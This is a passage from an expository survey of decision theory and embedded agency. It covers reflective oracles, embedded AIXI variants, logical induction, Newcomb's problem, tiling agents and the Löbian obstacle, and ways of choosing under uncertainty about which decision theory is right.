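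Anyone can stop this process at any time and use its current guesses, but there is no way to know how good they are. A program may run for a billion steps before its output conflicts with an answer that had looked safe.

The oracle's answers are much easier to find in some finite cases, such as when a finite list of programs query the oracle only about each other and each can make only a limited number of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues turn this case into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers. For *n* questions and at most *B* oracle calls per program, the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Three players are enough for the contrary program. An agent can therefore use any method for finding equilibria to get the answers, although this may take a long time if the list is long.

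### Learning about agents of one's own kind

So far, each agent has known the others' code. Usually an agent must learn how others behave, starting from a set of possible strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an endlessly repeated game eventually play almost a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who expect others to use strategies from that set.

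In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such set contains only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a player is unsure which of these strategies its opponent is using, its best response is also in the set. But adding the strategy "copy the other player's last move" may put the best response outside the set. A player that predicts others well usually has to be more complex than they are.

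Strategies that use a reflective oracle avoid this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the set of all such strategies contains every computable strategy. The set also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face. If these players repeatedly play a game they know, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had suggested this result without proving it.

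The players don't need to know the game, or even that there are other players. If they don't, they use *Thompson sampling*, in which they pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. The probability that each player's strategy is within any chosen margin of the best response approaches 1. Players who only maximized expected reward might never learn enough, because they could forever avoid an action they believed was dangerous.

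All of these strategies can be limit-computable, but the results don't specify how long the players take to learn. The players must also share an oracle. When several equilibria exist, the oracle in effect selects one for everybody, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate agents share one. The assumption is more reasonable for an agent that predicts only itself and its surroundings, since it can use the same oracle for both.

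### Universal agents inside their world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it doesn't appear in any of the environments it considers. It also treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside, like those of a person playing a video game.

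An obvious way to treat AIXI as part of its world is to have it predict its own actions and observations as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result *joint AIXI*. They test it on a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action.

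They prove this for sequences chosen to defeat the predictor, and don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. The predictor's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. They found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The predictor then eventually learns any environment without randomness, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open question.

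*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also objects that joint AIXI is probably harder to approximate than the environments it considers. The paper replaces joint AIXI with a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor based on reflective oracles, whose set of hypotheses can include the agent itself.

An agent that predicts its own actions has to decide how far to trust itself. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in the robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones from experience, so it can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

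But the same caution can hold the agent back. Suppose it wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but has never jumped into the water. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. If it isn't sure that it will swim, it may never jump and so never find out. Wyeth proposed a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself will choose almost optimally, but he has since marked it as broken and doubts that it is true as stated.

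His agent gives every finite sequence of actions and observations a nonzero probability, so it avoids the division by zero that occurs in the five-and-ten problem. He leaves open what happens if the agent reads its own code and the probability of some action becomes extremely small. All of these agents have unlimited computing power.

### Prices for unproven sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for beliefs that an ordinary computer program can meet. It treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. Each day, the agent prices shares in a growing number of mathematical sentences, at between $0 and $1 per share. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps publishing new results.

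A *trader* is a program that decides each day, in a reasonable amount of time, what to buy and sell. It *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses don't. The market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader exploits it.

Savage's bettor, who had to risk money on a remote digit of π, could use these prices. If the agent kept pricing shares in the claim that such a digit is 7 at 20 cents, a trader could sell them every time and make unlimited profits as the digits became known. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. The agent can thus have a sensible probability for a digit without first computing it.

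The agent can also have beliefs about its own beliefs. One example is the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". It is true if the price is 40 cents, so a trader should buy, and false if the price is 60 cents, so a trader should sell. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the price approaches 50 cents. Each day's sentence is either true or false, but traders can't profit from this because the rules don't let them switch abruptly from buying to selling when the price changes slightly. The algorithm uses a fixed-point theorem to set prices, as in the proof that reflective oracles exist.

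The criterion constrains beliefs about actions less. Suppose an agent never takes the $10 and believes it would get nothing if it did. No trader can profit by betting against this belief, because a bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is never settled. The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it considers worse. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one.

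Exploration can be disastrous if the agent tries an irreversible action, such as shutting itself off. It can also give misleading results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. If the agent learned from its random thefts, it would conclude that stealing is a good policy.

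The logical induction criterion also guarantees nothing at any particular time. If someone replaced the prices for the first million days with nonsense, the market would still meet the criterion, because a trader could make only a limited profit in that time.

### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for choices instead of beliefs. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. A *hypothesis* is a fast program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two requirements:

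- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, always takes $5 and correctly estimates $5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" predicts a higher reward, so the agent must test it. Each test yields the predicted $10, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis. From some day on, the agent's estimate must be at least $10. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it must then take the $10 nearly every day. A spurious proof makes no difference, because the agent judges hypotheses by the rewards they bring.

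The agent doesn't need any probabilities for its own actions, so it avoids both the division by zero and the dispute over whether deliberators may predict themselves. It can also handle a predictor. Suppose it can take $5 or a closed box, and someone who knows its code puts $10 in the box only on days when it will take the $5. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that taking the box will yield $10, it finds the box empty, so it learns to take the $5. It then leaves a full box behind nearly every day. No agent with this code could ever collect the $10, though a causal decision theorist would object that the money is already there.

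These requirements, too, apply only in the limit, since any finite number of bad choices is compatible with both. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets them and provides one guarantee at finite times. The algorithm runs an auction in which each hypothesis receives a small allowance and bids for the right to make the next choice. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so the agent's total estimates can never exceed its total rewards by more than the total allowance. If the agent has handed out $1,000 in allowances over 10,000 decisions, it has overestimated its rewards by at most 10 cents per decision on average.

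That limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards, but not how long it takes to find a good hypothesis. An agent that encounters the 500-digit number only once might use that choice to test a bad hypothesis.

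## Checking whether the theory recommends its own use

An agent can test a rule for one kind of choice by following it and seeing what reward it gets. More generally, it can ask which theory its own theory recommends following. A *self-endorsing theory* recommends itself. Many plausible theories fail to do so in at least some situations, and philosophers disagree about whether this counts against them.

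### Methods that rank themselves

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis raised the question for beliefs. He considered someone choosing an inductive method, a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. She wants the most accurate method, but she needs a method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compared her to a reader of consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. The reader can't use the rankings until she has chosen a magazine to trust.

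Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argues that only immodest methods deserve trust, because someone who trusts a method that ranks a rival higher should switch to that rival. If the rival ranks a third method above itself, she should switch again. Her trust becomes stable only if she reaches an immodest method.

A theory can be immodest and still be unreliable. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

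He then applied the requirement to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied. To estimate the probability that the next item is of a certain kind, these methods add λ imaginary items to the sample, divided equally among the *k* possible kinds:

probability = (observed items of that kind + λ/*k*) / (sample size + λ)

Suppose someone has drawn ten balls from an urn of red and black balls, and eight were red. With λ = 0, the next ball has a 0.8 probability of being red. With λ = 10, the probability is 13/20, or 0.65. A larger λ makes the method learn more cautiously from the sample.

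Lewis proved that under Carnap's measure of accuracy, average squared error, exactly one value of λ is immodest for any given sample. But when every item in the sample is of the same kind, that value is 0. After seeing a single red ball, someone who uses λ = 0 is certain that all the balls are red. The method's estimate of its own error is therefore zero. Lewis thought it would be absurd to adopt this method after one ball. He kept the requirement of immodesty and preferred to blame the measure of accuracy.

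### Theories that recommend a different disposition

A theory of action is harder to test in this way, because having the theory can affect how well the agent does. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses the self-interest theory, on which each person's supremely rational aim is that their own life go as well as possible. He imagines a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The man promises the only other driver a large reward once she has taken him home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and he spends the night in the desert.

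Parfit's hitchhiker would have done better if he had been disposed to keep promises even at a loss. He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. The person in the toxin puzzle has the same difficulty.

Another of Parfit's examples is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books. Then her work would bore her, and she would be less happy than she is now.

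Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. He denies that being indirectly self-defeating makes the self-interest theory fail in its own terms. The theory gives the stranded man one aim, that his life go well, and it does not also give him the aim of being self-interested. If he can become trustworthy, and this would make his life go better, the theory recommends that he do so. His night in the desert results from a disposition the theory recommends giving up. If merely believing the theory made his life worse, it would also recommend that he believe something else, and Parfit would call it *self-effacing*.

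A self-effacing theory makes sense as a criterion even if it is a bad decision procedure. For example, someone may hold that only happiness is worth having and also that people who constantly aim at happiness end up with less of it. She can consistently conclude that she should aim at other things.

Parfit thinks a moral theory fails in its own terms if its aims are achieved less well when everyone *succeeds* in following it. According to Robert Adams (1989), Parfit argues that the self-interest theory, consequentialism and common-sense morality are each self-defeating in some way, but that only common-sense morality fails in its own terms for that reason. Suppose that two parents can each save either their own child from a small harm or the other's child from a larger one. If both give priority to their own child, as common-sense morality requires, both children suffer the larger harm. Two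 self-interested players in a Prisoner's Dilemma also do worse when both succeed in following their theory. Parfit doesn't count this against the self-interest theory, because that theory is about what is rational for each individual and is not a code for a group.

*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against the view, defended in *Reasons and Persons*, that a moral theory need not be flawed if it is only indirectly self-defeating. Parfit's view also has an awkward consequence in the case of the man in the desert. If he makes himself trustworthy, gets home and pays, the self-interest theory implies that he was rational to become trustworthy but irrational to pay.

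### Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory has the same consequence in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

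Causal decision theory treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change them. If *q* is its probability that the opaque box is full, then:

value of taking one box = 1,000,000 × *q*

value of taking both = 1,000,000 × *q* + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the agent takes both.

Now suppose the agent hears about the game before the predictor examines it, and can rewrite its own program. The predictor's forecast will depend on that program, so causal decision theory takes this effect into account:

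- If the agent keeps its theory, it will take both boxes. The predictor will fail to foresee this only 1% of the time, so the agent can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000.
- If it turns itself into an agent that takes one box, it can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

The agent therefore rewrites its program. If it hears about the game only after the predictor has filled the boxes, rewriting would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, so it keeps its theory.

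But causal decision theory doesn't recommend becoming an agent that takes one box in every such game. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on Monday, with future games in mind. It has a reason to change its response only where the change will affect what somebody else does. A copy of the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same issue as a predictor:

| Situation | Predictor or copy uses the program from after Monday | Predictor or copy uses the program from before Monday |
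|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both boxes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | cooperates | defects |

With the payoffs used earlier, an agent and a copy made on Tuesday will get 10 each if the new program cooperates and 1 each if it defects, so the agent writes a program that cooperates with that copy. Nothing the agent writes on Monday can influence a copy made on Sunday, and defecting against that copy earns one more point whatever the copy does, so the program defects against it. Researchers sometimes call the resulting theory "son of CDT".

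### Whether failing the test matters

*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, does not depend on dates in this way. An agent that follows it chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters. The predictor has worked out this output, so supposing a different choice means supposing a different prediction too. The agent therefore values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, whether or not the predictor has already filled the boxes, so it never has a reason to rewrite itself for this problem.

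Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. In the smoking example, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Whether the agent has the gene doesn't depend on a prediction of what the agent's procedure will recommend, so functional decision theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory.

Supporters of this test count it against causal decision theory that the theory recommends its own replacement. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) regard a theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. The replacement is also inelegant, because its choice in Newcomb's problem depends on when the predictor made its prediction. An agent that takes one box in some cases because it wants the million seems to have little reason to turn the million down in others just because the prediction was made earlier.

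Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards a disposition, but that acting on the disposition is still irrational. Lewis, one of them, wrote in 1981 that the predictor reserves the riches for irrational people. Those who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty, so they had no million to take when they chose. On this view, the agent rewrote itself rationally but will act irrationally when it turns down the extra $1,000, as does the man who pays for his ride after he gets home.

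The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close this gap in 1986 by arguing that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is rational to have. This resembles what Thorstad calls indirection, the strategy of judging a choice by the procedure that produced it. Similar doubts apply, since even the best disposition can lead to an act the agent has good reason to avoid.

Lewis required inductive methods to recommend themselves but defended causal decision theory, which doesn't recommend itself. These positions are compatible because the two tests differ. An inductive method's accuracy doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it, so if a method ranks a rival higher, its own estimates are worse by its own standard. When causal decision theory recommends a program that takes one box, its evaluation of each act stays the same. It recommends the program because the predictor pays agents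 for having it, and someone could pay agents for having any program. If a predictor gave $1,000,000 to every agent that did not follow functional decision theory, that theory would also recommend its own replacement.

Supporters of functional decision theory exclude such offers as unfair. Demski and colleagues say it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++. By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, since the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes. A causal decision theorist can answer that the predictor responds to a forecast, and that the agent, when it chooses, has no more control over that forecast than over its programming language. Supporters who appeal to fairness therefore assume an answer to the disputed question of whether an agent should evaluate its act alone or everything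 that depends on its procedure.

Functional decision theory also has an awkward consequence. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor puts the million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, will leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that follows the theory takes only the million, although it can see that taking both sums would make it $1,000 richer. The theory's defenders answer that agents who would take both almost never see a full box. That is a strong reason to be an agent who would take only the million, but it may not persuade someone who can already see both sums.

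A criterion's failure to recommend its own use is therefore weak evidence that it is false. The failure matters more for an agent that can edit its own program, because such an agent won't keep the criterion as its decision procedure. Both sides would install a program that takes one box if they could finish it before the predictor made its prediction. They disagree only when the prediction or the copy already exists.

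### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that is content with its theory may still want a better program, such as one that searches faster. It then has to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

The agent was meant to rely on something like proof because small risks accumulate. If each of the agent's rewrites of itself carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, a hundred rewrites would carry a 63% chance of at least one. Proofs add no separate risk at each step, provided the axioms are true. A computer chip is also predictable enough for proofs about a program to be informative, while the world outside the chip seldom is.

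Suppose that an agent takes an action only if a formal system *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. To approve the successor, it has to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. The agent must show that every action the successor takes really is safe.
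3. For this it needs to prove, for every action, "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The agent can therefore approve only a successor whose possible actions it has already checked one by one, which would defeat the purpose of building a faster one. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent can't remove it by using a system that asserts the soundness of its own proofs, because by Löb's theorem that system would prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones. Its approval of itself would then be no evidence that it is safe.

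The agent can, however, trust a system weaker than its own. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₁ can approve a successor that uses *T*. *T*₂ adds the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that starts with *T*₅ can build a successor that uses *T*₄, which can build one that uses *T*₃, but the fifth successor has only *T* and can't approve another successor that uses *T*.

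Starting at a higher number only postpones the end of the sequence. Continuing past the finite numbers, as Lipman did with his levels of decision, doesn't help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at level ω can trust the system at any finite level, but as soon as it picks one, say *T*₁₀₀₀, only a thousand further steps remain. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, which is a drawback for a program meant to improve itself.

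Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by logic alone, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. They had only a crude extension for agents that use probabilities, and no good method for agents with limited computing power.

Too much trust is also dangerous, as Yudkowsky showed with the procrastination paradox. An agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button, but it may wait if it can prove that a successor will ensure that the button gets pressed. If every agent in an endless series accepts the next one's proof, each may wait, and nobody ever presses the button.

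When Yudkowsky presented the work online, one reader objected that there are so many possible designs for an AI that research on any one of them is unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that someone who couldn't describe a perfect chess player even with unlimited computing power would be too confused about chess to build a limited one. He admitted that the analogy might not hold for self-modifying agents.

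### Trust without proof

The obstacle also affects ordinary logics of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows this for the standard one, which assumes that an agent knows what it believes and never believes a contradiction. If the agent can also think about sentences that refer to its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to believing as it does to proving. The argument is short:

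1. The agent believes that it doesn't believe any contradiction.
2. It therefore believes "if I believe this contradiction, then it is true", because the first half is false.
3. By Löb's theorem, it believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach offers two weaker logics that avoid this result. They let an agent reason about its own beliefs without contradicting itself, but consistency alone does not give the agent a reason to trust a successor's choices.

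Another approach is to replace proof with probability. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They build on this using *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is related to functional decision theory. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

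In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. A causal decision theorist would therefore bind itself to this policy in advance, but if it hasn't done so and sees heads, it refuses to pay. An updateless agent pays even if it hasn't bound itself.

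In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, covering every situation, at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that results depend only on its outward behaviour. It could gain just as much by choosing the rewritten agent's behaviour directly. They find this unsatisfying because an agent that has already planned every later choice doesn't need to trust anyone.

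The version that chooses one action at a time does have to trust choices it hasn't worked out, and this can leave it with a worse outcome. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, so it may press red both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself.

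The proof for this version needs more assumptions. The agent must not face coordination problems like the one with the buttons, it must know what rule it follows, and each rewrite may change its response to only one situation. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its best choice as accurately as if it knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results sketches. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out an agent rewriting itself when it expects to do equally well either way.

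A bounded agent has a further difficulty with updateless decision theory, because the commitments it would have made earlier depend on what it believed before it had time to think. Under logical induction, those early beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on such beliefs would solve the problem, but they have no proof.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification because, by Rice's theorem, no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. It proposes instead that a self-improving system rely on approximate trust in its successor over a limited period.

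Approximate trust avoids the Löbian obstacle but lets risk accumulate across rewrites, which proof was supposed to prevent. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, a hundred rewrites have nearly a 10% chance of at least one. An agent that wants to keep the total risk below 1% can approve at most ten rewrites. Before the eleventh, it needs a safer way to rewrite itself or a check on its successors that doesn't depend on its own estimate of the risk.

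## Acting when unsure which theory of rationality is right

An agent may have read the arguments about Newcomb's problem and still be unsure which side is right. It has to choose between one box and both anyway, and it doubts every theory it could use to decide.

### Weighing theories by credence and stakes

Causal decision theory's main rival in this dispute is *evidential decision theory*, which weights each outcome of an option by how likely it is given that the agent takes that option. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so under this theory the agent should take one box.

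MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should take this kind of doubt into account. The agent multiplies the value an option has under each theory *D* by its *credence* in that theory, meaning how probable it considers the theory, and adds up the results:

value of *a* = Σ *C*(*D*) × *V*(*a*, *D*), summed over all decision theories *D*

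Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem is 99% sure of causal decision theory and gives evidential decision theory the other 1%. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent values money in proportion to the amount. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is better by $979,000. Under causal decision theory, taking both is better by $1,000. Weighted by the agent's confidence in each theory, the advantage of taking one box is 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790, and the advantage of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. The agent therefore takes one box, although it is nearly certain that evidential decision theory is false.

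The stakes can also be equal under both theories. Suppose the opaque box holds $20 or nothing, the other box holds $10, and the predictor never errs. The two theories recommend different choices, but each values its recommended choice at $10 more than the other. The agent then follows whichever theory it considers more likely. MacAskill used to be a firm one-boxer, but he feels almost no inclination to take one box in this version. He concludes that the usual intuition for taking one box reflects high stakes and a modest credence in evidential decision theory.

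Two more games illustrate the effect of stakes. In the first, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds a wish that will save a million children if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. It seems wrong to risk the children for gum. In the second, the transparent box holds such a wish, and the opaque box holds another wish and some gum if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box. Here it seems wrong to leave the transparent box. An agent that plays both games at once and weighs the theories takes one box in the first and two in the second. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory supports this combination, but under either theory it avoids risking a million lives for gum.

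One could object that people feel this way because they can't fully believe the choice has no effect on the boxes. MacAskill replies that his judgments stay the same if ten thousand lives replace the gum. One philosopher's intuitions about extraordinary cases are thin evidence. He also mainly argues about what would follow if agents should weigh theories, and doesn't try to prove that they should.

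When an agent weighs theories by both credence and stakes, a theory with high stakes can determine its choice even if the agent has little credence in that theory. *The evidentialist's wager* (MacAskill et al., 2021) applies this to an altruist. If a thousand agents think alike and face the same choice, evidential decision theory counts one agent's choice as evidence about what all thousand will do, whereas causal decision theory counts only what that agent brings about. A $10 difference per agent then amounts to $10,000 under the evidential theory and $10 under the causal one. The paper concludes that the altruist should follow evidential decision theory even if the altruist has significantly more credence in the causal theory. Someone who doubts this method could take the result as a warning, because any theory with large enough stakes could control the agent's choices.

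### Putting theories on one scale

Causal and evidential decision theory are easy to compare because they agree whenever a choice gives no evidence about anything it doesn't affect, so a dollar can count the same under both. Theories that disagree about risk are harder to compare.

As an invented example, suppose an agent can take $36 or toss a coin for $100. One theory maximizes the expected number of dollars, and a more cautious one maximizes the expected square root of that number:

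| Theory | $36 for certain | Coin toss for $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dollars | 36 | 50 |
| Expected square root | 6 | 5 |

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure $36 and a coin toss for money. It has 80% credence in a cautious theory, which scores the $36 at 6 and the toss at 5, and 20% credence in a theory that scores them at 36 and 50. If the agent weights these scores by its credences, the $36 gets 12 and the toss gets 14, so it tosses the coin. If it first converts the cautious scores into sure sums, the toss is worth $25 under the cautious theory. The weighted totals are then 36 for the $36 and 30 for the toss, so it takes the $36. Neither theory specifies which method to use. The problem is worse if a theory only ranks options, because the agent then has no score differences to weigh.

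Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* (2024) adopts a remedy that MacAskill proposed for moral theories. It treats each way of converting between the theories' scales as a separate theory with its own credence. The agent can then weigh its uncertainty about the scale along with its other uncertainties, provided it can assign a credence to every conversion.

### Doubting the rule

An agent can also doubt the rule of weighing theories by their stakes. A second rule is to follow the theory it considers most likely. The agent that is 99% sure of causal decision theory takes both boxes under the second rule and one box under the first. If it is unsure which rule is right, it needs another rule to choose between them, and it can doubt that rule too, even if thinking takes it no time or effort.

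Even an agent that is sure about weighing can get stuck, because weighing has a causal and an evidential version. In an example of MacAskill's, Sophie can take one box or two, and the number of lives she saves depends on her choice:

| Choice | Value under evidential theory | Value under causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 2 million | 2 million |
| Both boxes | 1 million | 3 million |

Sophie's credence is 51% in evidential decision theory and 49% in causal decision theory. The causal version of weighing uses these credences, which make taking both boxes worth 1.98 million lives, so it recommends taking only one. But Sophie also believes that she is typical, and that what typical people do is good evidence of which theory is right. If she takes both boxes, her credence in the causal theory will rise to 60%. The evidential version of weighing uses that figure, which makes taking both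 boxes worth 2.2 million lives, so it recommends taking both.

A single rule for handling doubts at every level wouldn't end the regress. Tarsney (2019) points out in a draft of *Metanormative Regress* that an agent could doubt that rule too, and would then need another.

MacAskill replies that the objection also applies to ordinary decision theory. If it is arbitrary to stop at some level, it is also arbitrary to account for doubts about the facts but ignore doubts about the theory, as ordinary decision theory does. He adds that the rules an agent takes seriously will usually agree on what to do. Where they never agree, he thinks there may be no fact about which option is most rational. An agent can check whether its rules agree, but this advice doesn't help it choose when they never do.

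### Norms that bind agents who doubt them

Tarsney argues that the regress forces philosophers to accept *normative externalism*, the view that at least one norm binds agents whatever they believe about that norm. The opposite view, *internalism*, holds that a norm binds only agents who have enough confidence in it or in its verdict. He considers an agent that can calculate without limit but has no special insight into which norms are true. In outline, the argument is:

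1. If internalism is true, an agent that doubts a norm may not act on it until it has taken its doubt into account.
2. If some rival norm that it takes seriously gives a different verdict, taking the doubt into account requires a norm at a higher level.
3. A reasonable agent has some doubt of this kind at every level.
4. So if internalism is true, a reasonable agent may never do anything.
5. That is absurd, so internalism is false.

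His second argument doesn't depend on the regress. Suppose a norm could require an option only if the agent gave at least a 50% chance to its being required. An agent that put the chance at 47% could then conclude with certainty that the option was not required. But doubting that an option is required shouldn't be enough to prove that it isn't. And if believing an option to be rational always made it rational, there would be nothing for such beliefs to be right or wrong about.

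Brian Weatherson holds a broad version of externalism, on which the true norms for acting on one's factual beliefs apply to everyone, including people with good evidence against those norms. Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, quotes his example of Frances, who rightly believes that one may lie to prevent a murder. Brilliant Kantian professors then give her strong reasons to believe that lying is always wrong. A man with an axe comes to her door and asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should believe that lying would be wrong, but should lie anyway.

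This ends the regress immediately, since Frances's doubts make no difference to what she should do. It also gives her nothing to work with, because she can't tell which of her moral beliefs is the true one. Abelard Podgorski has raised a more serious problem. Suppose, to put his case in terms of a machine, that an agent can switch it on and get outcome X or outcome Y, or leave it off, which is worth 0. The outcomes are equally likely, and so are two moral theories:

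| Theory | Outcome X | Outcome Y |
|---|---|---|
| First theory | 1 | −2 |
| Second theory | −2 | 1 |

Under either theory, switching the machine on is worth −0.5 on average, so the broad view requires the agent to leave it off. But suppose the agent also knows that someone who knew the true theory has set the machine to produce the better outcome. Switching it on is then certain to be worth 1, yet the broad view still requires the agent to leave it off. Tarsney considers this objection nearly decisive.

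His own version exempts only one norm, the *enkratic principle*, which requires agents to act on their beliefs about what reasons they have. His working formula is to maximize expected *choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for taking it, and the agent averages this over the theories and outcomes it considers possible. Under this rule, the agent should switch the machine on. The rule also applies to agents who doubt it, so they need no higher rule.

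On Tarsney's view, an agent's beliefs about rationality have no such influence on what it should choose. Suppose an agent gives 60% credence to a moral theory on which one option is better by 1, and 40% to a theory on which another option is better by 5. The second option has the larger expected advantage, 2 compared with 0.6. Tarsney's principle requires the agent to choose the second option even if the agent is convinced that rationality requires following the moral theory it gives the most credence.

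An agent could have this calculation built in and use it without consulting a further rule. But telling an agent that the true rule applies to it anyway doesn't help it decide whether to weigh theories or follow its favourite. Tarsney's principle explains how such an agent could act rationally, though the agent may be unable to tell that it has done so.

Tarsney's view also fits doubts about morality better than doubts about decision theory. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about what to do. Their dispute therefore seems to be about what rationality requires, and Tarsney gives doubts of that kind no weight. If so, his principle doesn't support MacAskill's weighing of the two theories. Applying the principle to Newcomb's problem even requires choosing one of them, because expected choiceworthiness there depends on whether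 the agent calculates it causally or evidentially.

### Whether an agent can rationally be mistaken about rationality

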